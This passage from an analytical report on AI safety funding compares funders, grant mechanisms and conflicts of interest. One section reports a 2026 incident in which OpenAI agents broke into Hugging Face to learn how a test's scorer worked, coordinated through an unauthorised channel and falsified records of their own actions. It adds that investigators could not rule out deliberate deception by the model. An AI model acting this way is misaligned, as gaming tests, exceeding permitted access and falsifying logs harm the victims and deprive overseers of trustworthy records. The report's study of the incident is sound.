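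These figures depend heavily on which money the compiler included. About two-thirds of the evaluation money is government funding for the Canadian, Australian and European AI institutes, and the Canadian and Australian budgets cover several years. The interpretability figure excludes investment in companies and the companies' own research spending. Goodfire alone raised $50 million from investors, and adding that sum would give interpretability about 49 times as much money and turn its apparent shortage of funding into a slight surplus.

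The investment is also a reason to doubt that founders copy whatever donors fund. Interpretability attracted new organisations despite receiving few itemised grants, so its founders may have been responding to scientific interest or the hope of investment. In AI security, investors put at least $218 million into four companies (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera). That would have encouraged imitators, although the dataset doesn't include founders' reasons for starting their companies.

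Because of the mismatch in timing, late funding can pay for work that others have already done. It can also pay for slower work that early researchers couldn't afford, such as maintaining tools and repeating experiments. Totals for whole topics don't show which happened.

### Activities with no significant project

In December 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, argued that the bigger problem was missing work. He suggested that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, let alone several. The main reason, he said, was that his organisation and other funders didn't receive promising applications for most of this work. His examples were:

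- policy development, advice and advocacy in important countries that get little attention
- better model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, and advocacy for them
- security software, such as tools to run almost all of a frontier developer's work in protected computing environments, or to detect and block the theft of model weights
- tools for detecting and monitoring dangerous AI behaviour in real use
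- ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, along the lines of Catalink, a proposed emergency communication system for nuclear-armed states
- better systems for tracking and reporting incidents
- technology for verifying international AI treaties

Muehlhauser's account is valuable because he sees far more funding applications than almost anyone else in the field. But he was also advertising a job that involved finding founders to fill these gaps, so he had a reason to emphasise them. A funder's applications also leave out work inside companies and governments, work that other donors support, and projects whose founders never thought of applying.

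Whether Muehlhauser was right about treaty verification depends on what "significant" means. By the time he wrote, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced its hardware grants, and Petrie and Aarne had published their FlexHEG designs. TamperSec had been working full time on secure enclosures since September 2024 and had built two versions. Several projects existed, but none was close to a system that two governments could use. If "significant" means a team large enough to build such a system, he was probably right.

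Founders can exaggerate gaps too. In the Catalyze list, TamperSec says its field has "no traction outside our organization", but Amodo and Earendil were working on nearby parts of the problem with money from the same fund. Almost any project can look unique or redundant, depending on how narrowly its field is defined.

Events in 2026 support some of his other examples. That summer, METR was still asking companies to log incidents systematically, after OpenAI had taken about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The US–China incident channel was also unfinished. These cases show that reporting and de-escalation needed more work, but not that nobody was working on them.

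Some gaps exist for good reasons. An activity may be too difficult for now, or it may need cooperation that companies won't give. Software for protecting model weights, for instance, is of little use unless a developer installs it. A funder needs to know why a gap exists before paying someone to fill it, because lack of money, lack of a founder and lack of a customer each call for a different response.

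Muehlhauser's claim is compatible with the evidence of duplication. The field can have 195 safety benchmarks and still lack a good way to report incidents, because a small team can publish a benchmark without anyone's permission, while an incident system needs companies and governments to take part. If that is typical, new organisations will tend to concentrate on work they can start alone.

### When overlap is worth paying for

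A second team is useful when a mistake would be serious and the team could notice something the first one missed. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good example, because OpenAI had to explain a failure of its own models and security. OpenAI published its account on 26 August 2026, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and one from Redwood.

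| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems, records and staff | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Outside help | CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers | An OpenAI researcher helped to check some of the data |
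| Left out | The exact prompt given to the agents | Earlier incidents in training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's safeguards and response |
| Control over the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms |

OpenAI could explain how the problem developed over several months, which warnings its staff missed and what it would change. The outside team had six days on OpenAI's premises and seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The team could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly.

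Within those limits, the joint report added a good deal. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the main unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack. It also explained the motive more clearly. OpenAI's summary describes agents looking for answers online as a primary driver of the incident, though it adds that many already had the correct answers and were trying to satisfy the test's scoring system. According to the joint report, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

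The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. The outside team also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records. This matters to anyone who uses such records to monitor agents.

A third account came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had published its own analysis on 29 July with code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers, while OpenAI and the outside team could read the agents' reasoning. The overlap was useful because each group had evidence or expertise that another lacked.

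But the accounts were not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the joint team's data, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the team's assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. The joint team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the joint team had collected its own data.

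The outside team also relied on OpenAI's technology. The three people had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis, including one where it overlooked a large amount of data, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A model from another developer might have made different errors.

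METR took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits it knew that companies might stop inviting outsiders if its report was too uncomfortable, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them other than what the report notes.

A second investigation is worth more when it is independent of the first. Suppose a company plans to spend $50 million on repairs after an incident, with a 20% chance that it has misunderstood the cause and the money will be wasted. An independent investigation that catches half of such mistakes would save $5 million on average (0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million). If the second team shares the company's data and assumptions and catches only one mistake in 50, it would save $200,000 on average, half of what METR's model use alone was worth.

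The same reasoning applies to less dramatic work. Two benchmarks for the same risk can check each other if they use different tasks and report results in a comparable way. Two teams that automate safety research can check each other too, if they publish their failures as well as their successes. If a team keeps its methods private, others can't tell whether its results confirm or contradict their own, and donors lose much of the benefit of paying for both.

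## How funders decide which work gets done

Frontier AI developers decide what their safety teams work on, and governments do the same for their institutes. But many AI safety non-profits depend on donations, as do some university researchers and people moving into the field. The few people who award grants therefore decide much of how work is divided among hardware, models, governance and field-building.

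### The main funders

Manifund, an online platform where donors pay for projects in public, keeps a running list of the field's funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives these figures, many of them estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff on AI safety (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
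| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | 2 |
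| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |

The rows add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders' giving is growing faster.

Both percentages are rough. Some money appears in two rows, as when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but it had not published a list of them by November.

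Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also uncertain. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which include more than AI. If a fifth of it went to other risks, the 2026 share would be 48%. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and counts biosecurity separately. The same post puts the 2025 figure at $351 million, compared with Manifund's $409 million, which includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Using the lower figure would cut the 2025 share to 69%.

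Funding looks slightly more concentrated by donor than by organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also put $29 million into SFF's main round for 2026 and tentatively offered about $5 million for Lightcone Commons' first round. If all of Coefficient Giving's money were theirs, the couple would account for about 56% of the 2026 total.

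About 140 staff would have to give out $1.85 billion, or $13 million each. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, which gives it a reason to prefer a few large grants to many small ones. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million date from 2026.

### How a funder finds work to support

Coefficient Giving usually starts with its own research rather than waiting for applications. A grantmaker studies a problem, looks for people who could work on it, investigates a plan and recommends a sum. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. The process can be very quick. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved $10 million for him to start an institute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and up to 100 by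 September 2027.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. This is more than 11 times the combined maximum offered by the two hardware funding calls. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier argued that more technical researchers should work close to policy.

A grantmaker who talks to dozens of organisations can notice that two of them plan the same tool, or that nobody is working on a problem they all mention. But the grantmaker will probably miss people outside that network, such as a chip engineer who knows nobody in AI safety. Funders can also cause duplication by urging established groups to grow, because those groups may expand into each other's work. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which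 is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Both may be good investments, but somebody still has to check whether a smaller group already does part of the new work.

In a call for proposals, the funder chooses the topic and applicants suggest projects. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed technical research areas and offered roughly $40 million over five months. A call can show whether anyone is able and willing to fill a known gap, as the hardware calls did, but it is less useful for a gap the funder hasn't noticed. Since all the applicants read the same list, several may propose the most obvious project on it. The funder can avoid funding duplicates by comparing proposals, but it can't stop rejected applicants from seeking money elsewhere.

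A single funding call can also span several kinds of work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run with Macroscopic, offered around $10 million for research, writing and meetings on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI risks. One possible role for these countries is to help verify agreements as a neutral party. A diplomat and a network engineer could reasonably apply together, but most of the grants, at $100,000 to $2 million, would pay for only a small engineering team.

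### Panels that rank applicants

SFF uses a panel method called the S-process. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given what the applicant has already received. The participants then take turns giving money to the applicant for whom they think the next dollar would be most valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the method as imperfect but good enough that people can take part honestly.

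An invented example shows how the turns work. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $200,000 to give in steps of $100,000, and they score the groups as follows:

| Applicant | Ana's score for the first and second $100,000 | Ben's score for the first and second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing group | 10, then 2 | 9, then 1 |
| Policy group | 7, then 5 | 3, then 1 |
| Hardware group | 1, then 0 | 8, then 6 |

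If they gave separately, each would give $100,000 to the testing group. Ana would give her other $100,000 to the policy group, and Ben would give his to the hardware group. The testing group would get $200,000, although neither thinks the second $100,000 would do much good.

In the S-process, Ana goes first and funds the testing group. Ben values a further grant to that group at only 1, so he funds the hardware group. Ana then funds the policy group, and Ben gives his last $100,000 to the hardware group, where he values it at 6. The money that would have duplicated Ana's grant goes to a better use, and the hardware group receives $200,000 despite Ana's low opinion of it. A panel can therefore fill a gap that most of its members overlook if one member with a budget values the work highly.

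Ana could cheat by claiming the testing group is worthless. Ben would then fund the testing group, and she could give all her money to the policy group. Mowshowitz thinks such tricks would be obvious to the other participants, and says SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try them.

Workload is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in four SFF rounds, says the 2026 panel had over 200 applications to assess even after an initial filter, and that evaluators should in theory spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. He spends much longer, but admits in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, his guide for donors after an earlier round, that he relies substantially on rules of thumb. Hurried evaluators will probably do better with organisations they already know, so an overworked panel can lose its main advantage over a central funder.

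The amounts are also hard to predict. SFF's main round recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, more than twice its upper estimate. The Freedom track, one of three, received $31.2 million, when SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The evaluators' curves did not fully determine the final decisions. The company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said it had declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended.

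Lightcone Commons, which the grantmaker Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar process and is open to any donor. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside their own areas. This saves time, but an application that falls between areas may not get a careful reading. The platform expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round and charges 5% on top, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform.

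### Individuals with budgets, and prizes

Some funds let individuals make grants alone. SFF has about 40 "speculators", who can each award $400,000 to $500,000 between its main rounds. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", and Lightcone Commons invites some people to make immediate grants and repays them from the next round. These people can support a small project they know well without waiting for a committee to meet, but two of them could pay for similar projects without realising it. Manifund reduces that risk by making proposals and grants public.

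With a prize, the funder pays for a result and doesn't have to choose who will produce it. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier developers, in which the companies help check each other for problems such as agents escaping from test environments. A prize suits this task, which only the companies can do. It would be less helpful for most non-profits, because they need money before they start and several teams might do the same work for one reward.

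### Project Tailwind

All these methods still need someone to do the work. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a forum post, calls evaluating proposals "passive grantmaking" and argues for more deliberate help in starting organisations. Coefficient Giving is now trying this on a large scale. On 9 September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found organisations that reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Muehlhauser had earlier complained that funders were getting few promising applications for much of the missing work.

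Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Back an exceptional founding team or expand a proven organisation |

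Promising applicants write a proposal, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting. Software filters out submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic AI risks or that appear to come from an AI. Coefficient Giving also pays people who refer successful founders, employs talent scouts and holds pitch days. It does this because, according to *About Project Tailwind*, AI lacks the safety institutions of other dangerous industries, such as aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors.

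Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it would like to fund, which *Open Thread 451* describes as technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. A hardware-verification team can propose an idea that isn't on the list, because Coefficient Giving invites founders to pitch better ones. Coefficient Giving also says it is particularly interested in people who have built complex hardware or security-critical systems. The seed stage alone could pay one team more than both hardware funding calls combined. One successful application could therefore change the field, but that depends on the scouts reaching people in the chip industry.

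A call for founders could easily produce a second wave of similar start-ups. Coefficient Giving tries to prevent this by strongly advising applicants to talk to anyone who may already be working on their problem. A pre-seed grant can pay for those conversations, and applicants may propose a new team inside an existing organisation. This is sensible, but founders have a reason to conclude that their own organisation is necessary. The funder sees the competing pitches, so it is better placed to judge whether a new organisation is needed.

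Manifund's bulletin, updated less than eight weeks after the launch, describes the call but names no organisation started through it. Resolution doesn't count as one, because Coefficient Giving announced its grant to Resolution in July.

### How funders coordinate

Funders can also divide the work among themselves. Coefficient Giving used to make small grants to people who wanted to change careers. In September 2026 it handed that programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 95 career-transition grants, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller "rapid grants", averaging about $3,000. BlueDot takes an average of 12 days to decide on a career-transition grant and five to decide on a rapid grant. The handover makes good use of both organisations, because a grantmaker responsible for $13 million a year would have little time for a $3,000 request.

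The handover also gives BlueDot a lot of influence over new entrants. It can teach someone about AI safety, pay them to leave their job, give them up to $200,000 to start a project and then introduce them to Coefficient Giving or Longview. If its staff underestimate a type of applicant, such as mid-career hardware engineers, that mistake could affect those applicants at several of these steps.

Sharing applications takes less work than merging programmes. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai as a public repository where people can share evaluations and donors can coordinate. Grantmaking.ai's first $1 million round funded 33 of 581 applications. Some of the other 548 were weak, but applicants with good ideas can now reach more donors without writing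 everything again. Coefficient Giving may also show strong governance applications to more than 20 other philanthropists, each of whom gives far less than it does, according to a copy of its call for applications on Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

Funders can also issue a joint call for proposals. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org together offered up to $10 million, in awards of up to $1 million each, for research on the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents. The call closed in August 2026. A joint call lets researchers write one proposal instead of five, and lets funders compare all the projects before choosing.

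The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines contributions in a fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

Some people have roles at several funders. Moskovitz and Tallinn both support SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Mowshowitz evaluates for both. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, is also a Lightcone evaluator. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. These overlaps help funders avoid paying twice for the same thing, but they also mean that an applicant rejected by three funds may not have received three independent assessments.

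### Is one dominant funder a good thing?

A funder with more than half the listed money can see most of the field's plans. It can stop two grantees from building the same tool, pay for an organisation that needs $160 million, and promise support for long enough that people can leave secure jobs. Thirteen small funders would struggle to do any of this, especially if they didn't talk to each other.

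When Coefficient Giving overlooks a kind of work, the field neglects it too. Coefficient Giving has asked for more donors, and a summary of its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives two reasons: a wider base would make the field more resilient and would allow researchers to explore more directions. Reliance on one main funder may also discourage criticism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder. Transformer deserves credit for the disclosure, and there is no sign that the money changed the article, but a publication has an obvious reason to be careful about offending its main funder.

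Having several independent funders makes it less likely that a good project goes unfunded, but more likely that a harmful one gets money. If there is only one funder and it wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, that 30% get no money. If three funders have the same error rate but judge independently, and any one of them can pay for a project, fewer than 3% of good projects go without. But if each funder also has a 10% chance of approving a particular harmful project, the chance that at least one of the three approves it is 27%.

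The case for more funders is strongest for projects whose failure would waste only money, such as a prototype network tap that doesn't work. It is weaker for projects that could do damage, such as a political campaign that turns legislators against AI safety. SFF has tried to deal with such cases by asking a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The panel provides information but cannot block a grant.

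More donors won't necessarily fund a wider variety of work. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that AI safety policy in Washington depends on a handful of advocacy groups that use a narrow range of tactics and have every incentive to protect their position. New donors who want to influence policy would find few other places to give, so they might put too much into the existing groups and provoke a backlash, or give nothing. Mowshowitz expects that new donors, left to themselves, will favour safe, familiar choices or hand their money to large intermediaries that all make the same mistakes.

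If they are right, the field needs new organisations with different ideas as well as new donors. An unusual hardware project has a few possible funders. Tallinn's stated priorities at SFF include hardware controls, and the Germany-based GTR AI Safety Fund lists international agreements and verification among its interests. Neither needs Coefficient Giving's agreement to make a grant. But GTR expects to give only about $10 million this year across all its topics, so it could more easily start a hardware team than pay for the years of engineering that follow.

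Large institutions are also unable to fund some work. *Open Thread 451* points out that political candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. They need small donors, who rarely have staff to investigate what they are paying for.

### Money from AI and chip companies

Companies also give, and their interests can affect what researchers study. On 13 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's table omits the pledge, which at $50 million a year would rank seventh for 2026, just below SFF.

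The pledge could do a lot of good, because academic researchers often can't afford the computing power to run experiments with many agents, and Nvidia can supply it. But computing power is much more useful for experiments on models than for building a secure enclosure, and recipients can't use it to pay a lawyer or a research manager. A large gift of this kind therefore moves effort towards model research even if Nvidia attaches no conditions. The pledge's value depends on the price Nvidia used to calculate it, since the equipment costs Nvidia less to supply than customers pay.

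Relying on Nvidia for computing power also creates a conflict of interest. Hardware mechanisms could restrict how customers use Nvidia's chips, and limits on training could reduce demand for them, so researchers who depend on the company may hesitate to recommend either. Having an independent body allocate the computing time and letting recipients publish whatever they find would reduce this problem. Researchers may still have good reason to accept the offer, because the work may not happen otherwise. Research on agents that break into other companies' systems also has much less bearing on Nvidia's commercial interests than research on chip controls.

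Other companies also give their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service, for safety research on models with open weights. Mercor, whose platform supplies experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million, part of which may be given as those experts' time. Start-ups that sell AI training data can't apply, which excludes Mercor's competitors. The sums are modest, and the companies are open about the terms, but a student who learns to do research on one company's free service may keep using it.

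The OpenAI Foundation may already be the second-largest funder on Manifund's list. Its wealth depends on OpenAI's value, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team that makes its AI safety grants. It doesn't accept applications for these grants. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether it supports people who investigate or criticise OpenAI.

A pooled fund can weaken the link between a company and the researchers it pays for, since no single donor has to choose the projects. The Alignment Project may work this way. But its backers haven't published how much each gave, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its money the fund would lose if one of them left.

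Some funders have set stricter rules on financial conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving said in October that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, will by default donate the shares from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep a financial stake from influencing Coefficient Giving's policy grants. The couple's stake in Anthropic, worth about $500 million when Forbes India's *Change agents* described it, has belonged to a non-profit vehicle since early 2025. They can no longer profit from it personally, but they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

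Independent donors' money increasingly comes from AI as well. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer estimated at $37.8 billion in total when the company was worth $380 billion. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (reported in Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only part of that would go to AI safety. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of the companies will come to depend on their share prices.

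Anthropic has since gone public. In November, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person replied that Claude had estimated 10% but that they would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash could reduce the wealth of several apparently separate funders at once, and organisations that had expanded on this year's grants would be competing for what was left. Another reply suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth much less if AI had stalled.
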